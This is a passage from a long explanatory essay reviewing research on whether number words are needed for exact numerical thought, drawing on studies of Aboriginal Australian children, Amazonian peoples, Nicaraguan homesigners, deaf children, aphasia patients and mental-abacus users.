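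Butterworth, Reeve and Reynolds (2011), in *Using mental representations of space when words are unavailable*, found that Warlpiri- and Anindilyakwa-speaking children were also significantly more accurate at addition when they copied the two groups of counters as patterns. English-speaking children seldom did this and mostly counted. None of the 23 Northern Territory children used their fingers. Reeve concluded that counting words are "one strategy among others" for exact arithmetic.

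The evidence that copying improved memory for a single set is weaker. Butterworth and Reeve write that the most accurate cluster of younger Northern Territory children always used a spatial strategy, but their table shows only one child in that cluster.

Putting six counters back in their old places is also one-to-one matching, because the child can pair each new counter with a remembered position without thinking of six. Butterworth and Reeve acknowledge that the child may not intend to remember the number. The request to make one mat "like" another may even have encouraged children to copy the layout. The children's success still shows that people without number words can preserve an exact quantity, which is important evidence against the claim that such people can only estimate.

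The same strategy would have been little help in the Pirahã and Mundurukú experiments. An evenly spaced row of eight spools looks much like a row of seven, so it has no distinctive shape to remember once it is hidden. In an addition task, a child can put two remembered patterns side by side, but subtraction breaks a pattern up, and remembering the original helps only if the person also knows which dots have gone. Pattern copying fits Frank's argument that cultures can develop very different routines for dealing with quantities, though each routine works only for some tasks.

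### Were the English speakers counting?

Edward Gibson, who worked on the 2008 Pirahã study, objected that no group of children had come close to 100% on the Australian tasks, so all of them could have been matching approximately. He told the Associated Press that to find out whether number words help, researchers would need to find an age at which English-speaking children get nearly everything right, then test children of that age who lack the words.

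The memory scores support him. The researcher laid the counters down one at a time, so a child who could count to nine could have counted them and remembered the last word. Only three of the 13 Melbourne children did well, averaging 10 correct trials. Nine others averaged less than one correct answer across all their large-set trials. Western children usually learn at about three and a half to find the size of a set by counting, according to Izard and colleagues, so most of the Melbourne children were old enough. Either they could not yet count reliably or it did not occur to them to count. Butterworth and Reeve say that these children tended to rely on number words, but the researchers recorded only how many counters the children put down and where.

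The English-speaking children were therefore in some ways like the Mundurukú. They knew number words, but most got little use out of them when a set was large. Comparing these children with Warlpiri speakers tests whether number words help a child who does not yet count well, and the words seem not to help. Pica's team compared people who seldom count with adults who had counted for decades, and found a large difference in exact arithmetic. Both results can be correct, and together they suggest that the skill of counting matters more than the words.

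Butterworth's strongest reply is the task with sounds, because a child cannot copy the layout of a series of taps. But people can also estimate the number of sounds, and a child may remember a short series as a rhythm. Accuracy with large numbers that is too high for estimation would count against Gibson, but a lack of difference between the groups does not show this.

### How much English had the children heard?

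A second objection comes from Felicity Meakins, a linguist who has worked in the Northern Territory. She wrote in *Counting on language and cognition* (2008) that the Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa speakers aged five to seven, who supposedly had no counting words, had surely begun to hear English counting unless they were in bilingual school programmes. She wanted to see separate results for the four-year-olds.

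Butterworth and Reeve's results for children aged four and five partly answer her, because these children had had less time to pick up English numbers and still did as well as the Melbourne group. The older children's results are harder to interpret. The best of them copied the layout in only 27% of their correct answers for large irregular sets, so they must usually have relied on something else. Butterworth and Reeve say they may have learned from English counting practices, but their analysis could not separate this from the effects of growing up.

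Speakers of other Aboriginal languages do use English numbers to fill gaps. In *Dedicated comparatives aid comparisons of magnitude*, researchers asked 24 bilingual speakers of Pitjantjatjara, a language of central Australia, to name sets of up to twelve items. Eighteen switched to English, ten of them as soon as they got past two. Four others reached twelve without mistakes by combining Pitjantjatjara words. Because these speakers were bilingual, their answers show how easily a borrowed count list could enter a test, but not that the Warlpiri children had one.

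A later and larger study, *Culture-Independent Prerequisites for Early Arithmetic* (Reeve, 2018), tested 41 Anindilyakwa-speaking children who were almost seven on average and had little or no experience of counting. They did nine addition problems with counters, with totals between three and eight, and got 56% right. The best predictor of a child's score was visuospatial memory, which the researchers measured by tapping a series of blocks and asking the child to tap them in the same order. This memory also predicted how well 41 English-speaking children in Melbourne did at ordinary sums such as 3 + 5. Reeve and his co-authors take the similarity as evidence that the same mental abilities support early arithmetic with and without counting words.

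The children could have scored 56% without exact arithmetic, however. If they had only estimated each total with the precision of Pirahã adults, a coefficient of variation of 0.15, they would have got about 54% right. The researchers also gave the two groups different arithmetic tasks to suit each group's culture. They therefore could not make the comparison Gibson had asked for ten years earlier, between children of the same age who do and do not count reliably, on the same problems.

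## Is the difference due to language or to culture?

People without number words usually differ in other ways from the people researchers compare them with. The Pirahã do not keep track of their ages and use no currency or units of measurement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the "Cognitive Technology" of Number Words*. The French speakers who did better than the Mundurukú at exact subtraction had grown up with all of these. Low scores could therefore come from a lack of number words, too little practice with exact amounts, or both.

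Researchers have tried to separate the effects of language and culture by testing adults who use money but never learned to count, and neighbours who share a way of life but can count to different numbers. The results suggest that living among people who count does not by itself enable someone to work with large exact numbers, but they do not show that number words are the only other thing a person needs.

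### People who may not need exact numbers

Gelman and Gallistel, who think people are born with number concepts, responded to the Amazonian studies in 2004. Their side of the debate argues that the Pirahã and Mundurukú do badly because little in their lives requires them to register an exact number. The cognitive scientist Daniel Casasanto wrote to the journal Science that linguistic determinism was only one explanation that would predict Gordon's data. Gordon had not tested a similar group that had number words. Laurence and Margolis, who argue that some precise number concepts are innate, also deny that the experiments support linguistic determinism.

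One version of this objection is that the Pirahã are indifferent to large exact numbers. This would explain much of their performance, because someone who sees no point in exactness might still match a row perfectly when it takes no effort, as people did in Xagiopai, but settle for roughly the right number when it takes effort.

But the Pirahã did care about some things that depend on quantity. They had asked for counting lessons to protect themselves from traders, and one of Gordon's tasks offered a sweet as a prize. Indifference may also partly result from having no number words, since a person who cannot record an exact amount has little to gain from caring about it. If indifference is the whole explanation, people who cannot count should do well once they live somewhere exact amounts matter.

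### Adults who use money but never learned to count

Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29. The "language model" in the title is the language that other people use around a learner, not a computer program. The four could not hear enough to learn Spanish and had never learned Nicaraguan Sign Language. Each used homemade gestures with hearing relatives and friends, which makes them what psychologists call homesigners.

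The homesigners had not gone to school regularly, but they had jobs and earned money. All four could identify coins and notes and judge their relative value. Three of them beat chance on every money task, including deciding whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more or less than a 100-unit note.

For comparison, the researchers tested four hearing Nicaraguans who spoke Spanish but had no schooling, and two deaf users of American Sign Language (ASL) in their sixties. Elizabet Spaepen, who knew no sign language, explained the tasks to the signers with the same gestures she used with the homesigners. If those gestures had been unclear, the signers should have done badly too.

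In one task, people saw cards showing up to 20 items and used fingers, words or signs to say how many there were. They had no time limit, and when a homesigner gave a wrong answer, Spaepen indicated this and helped them correct it. The corrections made it clear that a rough answer wasn't enough, which Gordon's participants might not have realized. The homesigners were always right about one, two and three items but were right on only 44% of the larger sets. Most of these errors must have involved more than ten items, because their answers were nearly perfect up to ten.

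In six further tasks, people matched one set to another. They put down poker chips to match chips that stayed in view or that the researcher had covered, or they knocked on the researcher's fist as many times as she had knocked on theirs. In the other versions, they knocked to match a number of chips or put down chips to match a number of knocks.

| Task | Homesigners | Hearing, unschooled | Deaf signers |
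|---|---|---|---|
| Naming more than three items after a brief look | 31% | 34% | 50% |
| Matching one to three items | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Matching more than three items | 33% | 91% | 94% |

When nobody had time to count, the homesigners did about as well as the hearing Nicaraguans, so their ability to estimate seems normal. They did worse when the hearing group could count. Lack of schooling cannot explain this difference, because the hearing group had no schooling either.

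The homesigners' accuracy on the larger sets differed greatly between tasks. When the chips stayed in view, they got 61% right and were never off by more than one or two. If the six tasks had equal weight, the overall average implies that they got about 27% right on the other five. Someone who only estimated, with the coefficient of variation of 0.15 found among the Pirahã, would get about 26% right on sets of 6, 8, 10, 15 or 20 items, which made up most of the larger sets.

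The homesigners did better with visible chips because they used their fingers. They paired a finger with each chip and then used the fingers to decide how many chips to put down, although lining up the two sets would have been simpler. With knocks, where a running tally would have helped most, none of them used their fingers. To leave the homesigners' hands free, Spaepen and colleagues tried tapping on toes with two of the more capable ones, but these two still did not use their fingers. The homesigners applied their method of exact matching only to objects in front of them.

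In another experiment, the homesigners evidently knew that removing a single object changes the exact number, even if they could not work out the new one. Spaepen put between 3 and 20 objects in a box and held up fingers to show how many there were. She then stirred the objects, left them alone, doubled them, took one out or put it back, and asked how many were in the box. The homesigners repeated her gesture on 97% of the trials in which the number had not changed. They never repeated it when the number had changed, and 92.5% of their new gestures went in the right direction. These trials included some in which she removed one object from twenty, a difference too small to detect reliably by estimation.

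This result favours the view that number words are a tool over the claim that people without them have no idea of exact quantity. Spaepen and colleagues conclude, somewhat more strongly, that people without a conventional language do not spontaneously develop representations of large exact numbers. The two conclusions are compatible if a person can know that every set has an exact size without being able to represent exactly how big a particular large set is.

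Indifference is a poor explanation for these scores, because the homesigners handled money and the researchers had made clear that they wanted exact answers. But the experiment cannot show that the lack of number words caused the scores, because the homesigners had no conventional language at all. Spaepen and colleagues suggest that grammar might help by providing rules for building expressions from other expressions, and that stable symbols of any kind might reduce the load on memory. The homesigners had also missed much of the culture around them. They could see people exchange money, but they could not follow the talk about prices, ages and football scores from which hearing children learn what numbers are for.

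The homesigners had developed ways of communicating about quantity. In *Communicating about quantity without a language model* (Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow, 2013), four adult homesigners described short animations to a relative or friend. They worked number gestures into their gestured sentences. One described four sheep leaving a pen by making the gesture for "go" with four fingers extended. They also marked the difference between one thing and several, a little like an English plural. A seven-year-old homesigner did all this too, but his hearing mother did not, so he had probably not copied it from her. People can evidently invent number gestures and some grammar for them on their own. But none of the four adults had turned the gestures into a counting routine, although their hearing friends and relatives sometimes used a common Nicaraguan gesture for counting, quickly touching the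 fingers of one hand with the index finger of the other.

A larger study, *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults*, comes closer to isolating the effect of counting. It tested 30 deaf and 10 hearing adults, using 11 tasks. All the deaf participants lived among people who count, but their own counting ability varied. People succeeded fully only if they had memorised a sequence of number symbols, so living in a numerate culture was not enough. The sequence could be an unconventional one made of gestures that resemble quantities. Some had learned to track exact quantities as adults. If this is right, lacking a count list held the homesigners back more than lacking a full language did.

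### Neighbours who can count to different numbers

Comparing people within one community avoids many of the problems of comparing cultures. *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2022) compared 30 adults from the Tsimane', a people of about 13,000 who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Their language has number words up to 100, and they borrow larger ones from Spanish, but not everyone has learned the whole list. Half the participants, the "low counters", could count only to somewhere between 6 and 20, while the other half, the "high counters", could count past 40.

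In the main task, participants made a line of pebbles to match the number in another line at right angles to it, a task the Pirahã had found hard with spools and balloons. *We're only able to mentally represent an exact number* (Young, 2022) describes how the researchers adjusted the difficulty. High counters started with 10 pebbles, and low counters started with two fewer than the highest number they could count to. After a correct answer the next line had two more pebbles, and after a wrong one it had one fewer. The task ended when someone failed three times at the same number, matched three lines of 20 or more, or completed 20 trials.

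Pitt and colleagues then estimated each person's "switch point", the set size at which they stopped matching exactly and began to estimate. Below the switch point nearly every answer should be right, and above it the answers should scatter around the true number. Suppose someone matches eight pebbles correctly three times, then puts down nine, eleven and eight pebbles for lines of ten. Someone only estimating, with a coefficient of variation of 0.15, would get eight right three times in a row only about 3% of the time. So this person more likely matched eight exactly and began to estimate somewhere between eight and ten.

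The low counters' switch points averaged 7 and never exceeded 11, while the high counters' averaged 28. Only one person's switch point was higher than the largest number they could count to. The paper calls this "unambiguous evidence" that language makes large exact number concepts possible.

The average of 28 is less precise than it looks. Under the rules Young describes, nobody would have seen a line of more than 25 pebbles, so the figure must be partly extrapolated. It still shows that the high counters gave little sign of estimating within the test's range, and the difference between the groups is large in any case.

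Matching followed counting less closely than MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers* implies. Its example is a person who can count to 15 and starts making mistakes around 13 or 14, but no low counter did that well. Those who could count to 15 or 20 must have begun to estimate far below the end of their count list, perhaps because they did not know the later words well or did not think of counting. They stayed within the limit that Pitt and colleagues propose, but so would anyone who was bad at the task for some other reason. The stronger evidence comes from the people who could count only to about 6 to 10 and could not match more pebbles than that.

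The comparison within one culture may not have completely removed the confound. When the two lines ran side by side, so that people could pair the pebbles one by one, the high counters made no mistakes, but the low counters were right on only 70% of trials with more than five pebbles, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The people of Xagiopai had done almost perfectly on this kind of task without number words, so the low counters may have been less used to exact matching, or less concerned about it, than the high counters. But if counting teaches people to care about exact equality, we would expect this difference.

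### Could schooling or trade explain both?

How far a Tsimane' person can count depends partly on schooling and experience of trade, and both also give people practice with exact amounts. *Diverse mathematical knowledge among indigenous Amazonians* (O’Shaughnessy, Cruz Cordero and colleagues, 2023) pooled Give-N results from 332 Tsimane' teenagers and adults, who were asked for up to eight objects. People who can correctly give every number up to eight are called full counters. People were more likely to be full counters if they had more schooling or lived closer to the market town. For people of average age with no schooling, living at an average distance from the town, the researchers' model estimated the chance of being a full counter at 92% for men and 65% for women. The researchers attribute much of this gap to trade, which is mostly done by men.

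Adults can become full counters without schooling. Of the 96 adults who had never attended school, 58% were full counters, although none of the 182 unschooled children were. The high counters in the pebble experiment could have learned to count at school, at the market or both, and might have done well in the experiment because of other things they learned there. Schooling and trade would then explain both their counting and their matching, and knowing number words could be a sign of numeracy without being its cause.

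Two findings count against this. First, if practice with exact amounts mattered and number words did not, some low counters should have been able to match more pebbles than they could count. Only one of the 30 participants did, though this is weaker evidence than it seems, since many low counters were far from their limit. Second, *Procedures and principles of number* (Pitt, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) reports that among Tsimane' children and adults who had learned to count, those who could count higher understood the principles of counting better, while age and schooling did not reliably predict that understanding. How high a person can count therefore seems to reflect something more specific than years of schooling.

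However, people who have number words but lack the right practice can have odd gaps in their arithmetic. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues worked in a remote upriver village where most goods cost a multiple of five bolivianos. Some adults there who had never been to school were better at 5 + 5 than at 9 + 1 or even 4 + 1, and some could multiply by five more accurately than they could add one. Their skill followed local prices, whereas anyone who had learned numbers by repeatedly adding one should find 4 + 1 the easiest of these problems.

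An experiment could separate the causes better than any of these comparisons. Researchers could randomly split a group of low counters in two, teach one half more number words, and give the other half the same amount of practice in matching pebbles without words. If words matter in themselves, the first half's switch points should rise more than the second half's when everyone is tested again.

### Children who get access to language late

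Deaf children gain full access to a language at different ages, for reasons that have little to do with their culture. More than 95% of deaf and hard-of-hearing children have hearing parents who know no sign language. Those who will grow up speaking may wait months or years for hearing aids or cochlear implants. Children whose deaf parents sign to them from birth do not have this delay, and they generally do as well as hearing children on number tasks. Deafness itself is therefore unlikely to cause any difficulties that other deaf children have with number.

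*Language experience matters for the emergence of early numerical concepts* (Santos, Brownell and colleagues, 2023) compared hearing preschoolers with deaf and hard-of-hearing preschoolers who were learning spoken language. About 60 children aged three to six took part. Both groups were about four and a half on average, but the deaf and hard-of-hearing children had had their hearing devices for an average of only 41 months.

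| Measure | Deaf and hard-of-hearing children | Hearing children |
|---|---|---|
| Give-N task (highest level is 8) | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Choosing the larger set of dots | 69% | 83% |
| Vocabulary score | 63 | 114 |

The researchers then repeated the analysis using the children's "hearing age", the time since they first had a hearing device, instead of their age since birth. The differences between the groups on the number tasks disappeared, but the difference in vocabulary remained. On the number tasks, a deaf child who had heard speech for three and a half years did about as well as a hearing child of three and a half. If learning about numbers were just a matter of learning more words, the number gap should have persisted too.

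The analysis cannot cleanly separate the effect of hearing speech from that of growing older, because the children's age and their time with speech rose together too closely for the researchers to include both in one model. More time with speech also brings more of everything people do through speech, such as counting games, stories and instructions. The deaf children also did worse at choosing the larger of two sets of dots, a task that requires no number words and that adults without such words do well, so whatever held the children back was not specific to large exact numbers. Some may not have been sure what "more" meant, since they also scored lower on a test of that word.

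A later study, *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (Quam, Carrigan and colleagues, 2025), found the effect named in its title, although the researchers had predicted none. They tested 153 children in the United States aged three to seven. From birth, 57 had heard English and 27 had seen ASL. Another 41 had begun to learn English at two on average, and 28 had begun to learn ASL at three and a half. In a game about helping an elephant with peanuts stuck in its nose, the children had to notice whether one peanut was missing from a set of two or three.

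Since parallel individuation works in infants and in adults without number words, Quam and colleagues expected late access to language to make no difference. But the children who had language from birth were more likely to succeed. Neither the children's age nor whether their language was spoken or signed made a difference. The families of the late ASL learners had a lower socioeconomic status on average, but the effect of timing remained after the researchers controlled for this. In a further analysis, children also did better if they understood the cardinal principle, the rule that the last word reached in counting a set is the number of items in it.

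Parallel individuation may need early experience of language to develop normally in humans, even though other animals develop it without language. Or learning language late may have made it harder for the children to follow the game, pay attention or remember what they had seen. Both explanations make the results from Nicaragua harder to interpret. The homesigners made mistakes on 7% of sets of one to three objects, while the comparison groups made none. If late or missing language impairs tasks with two or three objects, part of a homesigner's trouble with fifteen may not come from lacking a word for fifteen.

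### Twenty number words and little use for money

The Awetý of Brazil are nearly the opposite of the homesigners, because they have a count list but use numbers for few of the purposes that people in cities do. About 365 Awetý live in five villages in the Upper Xingu region, where they fish, grow manioc and mostly barter with one another. They have no words for weeks, months or years and do not appear to count stretches of time, although someone planning a fishing trip may track its length with a knotted string.

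For *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (2026), da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues gave 13 tasks to 12 speakers of Awetý, which has number words up to 20. They also gave the tasks that required no spoken answers to 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese. People copied rows and scattered groups of wooden blocks, put down a block for each knock in a recording, and worked out how much fruit was left in a basket after some had fallen out. The tasks that tested exact numbers used 1 to 20. The two groups did about equally well on the tasks they were both given.

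This is evidence that people don't need a cash economy or a calendar to become exact about quantities. But school or other languages may have helped the Awetý participants. Some had learned a little arithmetic at local schools, and all spoke at least one other language.

The study also cannot show that number words set the limit on exact thought, because the researchers did not test anything above twenty. If words set the limit, accuracy should drop at 21 or soon after. Success up to twenty fits that view, but it also fits the view that number concepts are innate. Testing larger numbers would not have been enough with these participants, since many younger Awetý speak some Portuguese and could have counted in it. Older people would make a better test because they know little Portuguese, and Kamaiurá, another language that some participants spoke, also has number words only up to twenty. However,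 only two of the 12 participants were elderly. With groups of this size, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between Awetý and Portuguese speakers.

### When trade brings number words

Culture can also change a language's number words. Zariquiey and colleagues recorded improvised number expressions in seven Pano languages, including Sharanawa. They attribute these expressions, and the many numerals that Pano speakers have borrowed from Spanish, to economic pressure and contact with other peoples. Most of these languages now express "five" with the word for "hand", but Marinawa speakers say the equivalent of "pair and pair and single".

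In a related language, Shipibo-Konibo, the change has gone much further. Its speakers took a decimal system from Quechua, a language of the Andes, possibly in the early eighteenth century. They borrowed every numeral above two. Their word for five, for example, is *pitʃika*, from Quechua *pitʃqa*. For one and two they adapted words they already had. The word for two goes back to an expression meaning "with another body". The word for one combines "a few" with "body". People now count with it, but they can still use it to ask for "one or a few" plantains.

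Shipibo-Konibo speakers may have wanted a name for a quantity they could already think of, or they may have acquired the concept of exactly five while learning to count in Quechua. Borrowing alone is not enough to tell which came first, the concept or the word. It also complicates comparisons between peoples, because trade can give a community both number words and practice with exact amounts. The two would then tend to occur together even if the words had no effect on thought. However, the Pirahã have traded with outsiders without adopting number words.

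## Are number words needed for thinking, or only for learning?

Number words could help a person in two ways. An adult may use the word "seven" whenever they keep exactly seven things in mind, or learning to count in childhood may build an ability that later works without words. Studies of people who never learned to count cannot separate these possibilities, because such people lack both the words and anything the words might have taught them. Better evidence comes from people who learned to count and then lost the use of words, either for a few minutes in a laboratory or permanently after brain damage.

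Adults seem to rely on words to find out how many things there are, but they can calculate without words if they have other symbols, such as written numerals or an imagined abacus. Whether anyone could learn exact numbers without words is much less clear.

### English speakers who could not count

In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) gave 20 people from MIT and the surrounding area the matching tasks used with the Pirahã. The participants repeated radio news aloud as they heard it over headphones, which left them little chance to count. In pilot tests without the news, people counted the spools used in the tasks and made no mistakes.

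Frank and colleagues published a fuller version in 2012 with 35 participants. Each person did every task once for each quantity from 4 to 12. The table shows their results beside the coefficients of variation (CVs) of the Pirahã in Xagiopai.

| Task | English speakers, correct | English speakers, CV | Pirahã, CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one row | 91% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Unevenly spaced row | 97% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
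| Row at right angles | 86% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Hidden row | 84% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Spools dropped into a cup | 54% | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Both groups did well when they could pair balloons with spools, and worst when the spools disappeared into a cup one at a time. In the cup task, the English speakers' coefficient of variation stayed constant as the sets grew, which is the usual sign of estimation.

The two groups differed most on the row at right angles and the hidden row. On these tasks, the English speakers' CV rose with set size, which neither counting nor estimation should produce. Some participants said afterwards that they had mentally split the row into small groups or paired the objects one by one, and a few had tried to count anyway. Frank and colleagues suggest that people used such methods until they lost track, which would happen more often with larger sets, and then estimated.

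Unlike the Pirahã, the English speakers were too accurate in the cup task to have relied on estimation alone, although the researchers concluded that they had. Someone who only estimates, with a coefficient of variation of 0.14, would get about 38% of sets from 4 to 12 right, but these participants got 54%. Some of them probably managed to count during some trials despite the news.

A second experiment, with 15 people, tested which stage of the task the interference disrupts. Participants got 66% right when they repeated the news only while the researcher filled the cup, 87% when they repeated it only while laying out their balloons, and 53% when they repeated it throughout. Frank and colleagues infer that people need words mainly to work out how many spools there are, and much less to use the number once they have it. But the spools disappeared into the cup, whereas the balloons stayed in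 view and participants could check their row by eye. The difference may partly reflect how hard it is to keep track of things that are no longer visible.

Repeating the news might also have hurt performance simply by being distracting. To test this, Frank and colleagues asked 24 Stanford students to watch dots flash one at a time and then make a row with the same number of dots by pressing a key. Meanwhile, the students had to remember either a string of consonants or a series of positions in a grid. The researchers had adjusted the lengths of the string and the series for each student so that both were equally distracting during a different task, searching for an L among Ts.

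When students had to remember positions, they got 86% of the quantities right, and their CV fell as the sets grew, as expected when people count. When they had to remember consonants, they got 72% right and their CV stayed flat. These figures exclude trials on which a student misremembered the letters or positions, including more than half of the consonant trials, but the pattern was the same when the researchers included them. Distraction alone therefore does not explain the effect.

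The experiments show how English-speaking adults normally keep track of quantities, but they cannot show that this is the only way. English speakers count by silently saying words, so anything that occupies their speech will disrupt their counting, just as tying someone's hands would disrupt counting on fingers.

### Number words as a technology

Frank and colleagues take these results as support for their view that number words are a "cognitive technology". Language gives people compact labels such as "seven" and a routine for finding which label fits a set. Without the routine, a person can only estimate how many spools went into the cup and has no exact result to remember.

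On this view, counting adds to people's ability to estimate without replacing it, and adults fall back on estimation when they can't count. This explains why the difference between Pirahã and English speakers shrinks so much when the English speakers have to repeat the news aloud.

The English speakers were still more precise in the cup task, though. Frank and colleagues mention that a lifetime of mathematics may have made these speakers' estimates more precise, in which case learning numbers does change the underlying system a little. Students at a selective university may also be unusually good at such tasks, or occasional successful counting may have lowered their CV.

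### Calculating after losing language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often a stroke. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men with severe aphasia and extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men did no better than chance when choosing which of two pictures matched a spoken or written sentence like "The man killed the lion." None of them could put together a new sentence.

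They could still do arithmetic. Each got 19 of 20 subtractions right and 16 to 20 of 20 additions, including sums as long as 362 + 759. They scored 13 to 19 on multiplication and 11 to 19 on division. A former university professor with advanced training in mathematics scored lowest, and mostly had trouble with two-digit multipliers and divisors.

Some researchers had proposed that arithmetic relies on the mental processes used for grammar, since the order of the parts matters in both. The three men could not tell from a sentence who had killed whom, but they knew that 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers. They could also handle brackets. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. On 64 problems where this mistake was possible, each man got 43 to 52 right and made the mistake only one to four times.

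The men probably did not calculate in number words, because two of them handled such words poorly. The former professor could write the correct word for only 14% of quantities up to 20. But the men had not lost number symbols. All three were perfect with Arabic numerals up to 20, and when they saw a numeral, they could put down that many counters. The arithmetic problems were also in numerals, and the men could write down intermediate steps.

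The third man had kept more of his number words, so his results are weaker evidence for arithmetic without words. He could say how many objects there were only by counting up from one until he reached the right word, and he could not name zero, which is not part of the count list.

*Differentiating core and co-opted mechanisms in calculation*, a brain-imaging study of two patients with aphasia who could still calculate, raises the further difficulty that a brain may reorganise itself after an injury. If this happened in these three men, they may have calculated differently before they fell ill. Their results would still show that a person can calculate with very little language. But all three had learned arithmetic decades before their injuries, and Varley and colleagues accept that number words may be important when children first acquire number concepts.

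### Separate areas of the brain

Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson, who both worked on the experiments with radio news, later became leading critics of the idea that people think in language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) relies largely on evidence from aphasia and brain imaging. A network of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, responds when people understand or produce spoken, written or signed sentences, but barely responds when they do mathematics. Difficult mathematical problems activate a different network, which also responds to many other demanding tasks.

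They add that languages look well designed for passing on information. For example, common words tend to be short, and words that belong together tend to be close to each other in a sentence. They admit that some of these features could have other explanations.

This argument allows that number words can be a useful tool. Fedorenko and colleagues agree that people can compress the sight of nine objects into the word "nine", but point out that the numeral "9" would work just as well and does not engage the brain's language areas. *Cortical Localization and Dynamics of Elementary Mathematical Concepts* (2026) fits this view. Recordings of brain activity showed a pattern shared by written mathematical words and symbols after about 230 milliseconds. But the pattern mainly distinguished broad kinds of concept, such as whole numbers and fractions, so it is not evidence that the brain treats "nine"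 and "9" identically.

The newest study from Fedorenko's laboratory is about logic, but one of its tasks uses numbers. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) showed people how one list of numbers had changed into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and asked them to work out the rule. The brain's language areas responded little or no more when people worked out a rule than when they applied one they had already been told. Two people with severe aphasia could also work out such rules. One of them, aged 78, appears to be a man Varley tested about twenty years earlier, because his initials, age and cause of injury match.

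The comparison could miss number words if people silently named the numbers both when they worked out a rule and when they applied one, because subtracting one condition from the other would remove any trace of the naming. Drijvers, Small and Skipper object more broadly to this way of studying language. They argue that language is spread widely across the brain and that researchers would see this if they used more natural speech and fewer subtractions. If they are right, low activity in a few areas does not prove that people aren't using language. The aphasia cases avoid this problem because they depend on what people can still do.

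In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) accept that the areas are separate but deny that this makes thought independent of language. They suggest that language may become specialised as people gain practice with it, after it has shaped how they think. They give exact number as an example, since very few people could invent number words but almost anyone can learn them. Kean and colleagues say that their research does not address the role of language in learning to reason, so the two sides disagree less about number than their papers' titles suggest.

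Lupyan and Fedorenko and colleagues disagree more about adults. Lupyan cites studies in which people with aphasia also did worse at reasoning that requires no speech. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the brain damage often extends beyond the language areas. Their reply is convincing on whether reasoning requires language, because even one person who reasons well with almost no language shows that it doesn't, however many others have lost both abilities.

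Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, uses the success of language models to argue that language makes general reasoning manageable because it leaves out so much detail. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, barely more than 30 seconds of a poor-quality video call. The phrase "seven spools" likewise tells us only what the objects are and how many there are. This may be why number words are so useful, but a numeral leaves out the same details. Rothschild also leaves open how far language shapes human abilities.

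The imaging and interference results may be compatible. Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish the language areas, which deal with meaning and grammar, from nearby areas that plan the movements of speech. Silent counting might depend mostly on planning speech and remembering sounds. If so, repeating the news would disrupt counting even if the language areas had little to do with number. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

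### Fingers, tallies and an imagined abacus

The best evidence that people can hold large exact numbers in mind without words comes from the mental abacus. On a Japanese abacus, each column stands for a decimal place and has one bead worth five and four beads worth one. To show 49, a person moves four one-beads in the tens column and all five beads in the units column. With enough practice, people can calculate by moving beads on an imagined abacus. Their answers are off by exactly five more often than those of people who calculate in words, as if they had misplaced a five-bead.

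Frank and the psychologist David Barner studied children aged 7 to 16 who were learning this method in Gujarat, India. Many could add seven to nine two-digit numbers in under ten seconds, but very few could add even two four-digit numbers in that time. They were limited by the number of columns, with no apparent effect from the number of beads. Frank and Barner suggest that the children treated each column as a single object in visual memory, which holds only a few objects at once.

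They then asked experts in the method to calculate while repeating speech, which slowed or confused them only slightly. Tapping their fingers was, if anything, more disruptive, probably because they calculate by moving their fingers as though on real beads. Among American college students, repeating speech badly impaired mental arithmetic, while tapping did not affect it. So people can calculate without relying on words, though those who learned arithmetic through words usually do rely on them.

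Objects can also serve some of the purposes of number words. In *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance* (Vallée-Tourangeau, Sirota and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2016), people did long sums while continuously repeating "the". The repetition impaired their performance less when they could move numbered tokens than when they had to keep their hands down. A notched stick or knotted string can also record an exact number without words, but it only helps someone who has it to hand.

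People who have symbols for numbers may still have trouble calculating with them. The Oksapmin of Papua New Guinea traditionally count along 27 places on the body, from one hand over the head to the other. In a study that Frank describes, people with little experience of money had trouble adding eight and six this way. They could count out the first eight places but had no way to tell when they had gone six further. People who handled money more often had found solutions, such as using the other arm to keep track of the second number.

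All of this evidence concerns people who could already count, and the abacus pupils had almost certainly learned number words before they took up the method. It therefore cannot show that an abacus or written numerals could replace words for someone first learning about exact numbers. The closest case is that of the deaf adults in Nicaragua, who succeeded fully only if they had memorised a sequence of number symbols, which could be gestures. A learner may therefore not need spoken words, but the homesigners' difficulties suggest that fingers are not enough unless they are used in a fixed order.

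## How could learning words produce a new concept?

Many three-year-olds in the United States can recite "one" to "ten" without a mistake, but when someone asks them for four blocks, they grab a handful. They know the words and their order but not what most of them mean. Within about a year, the same children can count out four, seven or ten blocks. They may have attached words to number concepts they always had, or learning to count may have given them new concepts.

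It is not obvious how words could supply a new concept. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people can learn new concepts only by combining ones they already have. A child who can estimate and keep track of three objects seems to have no concepts that could combine to form the concept of exactly seven. Laurence and Margolis quote Stanislas Dehaene, who thought that teaching number to a creature with no idea of it would be like asking "a black-and-white TV to learn about colors".

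### From reciting to counting

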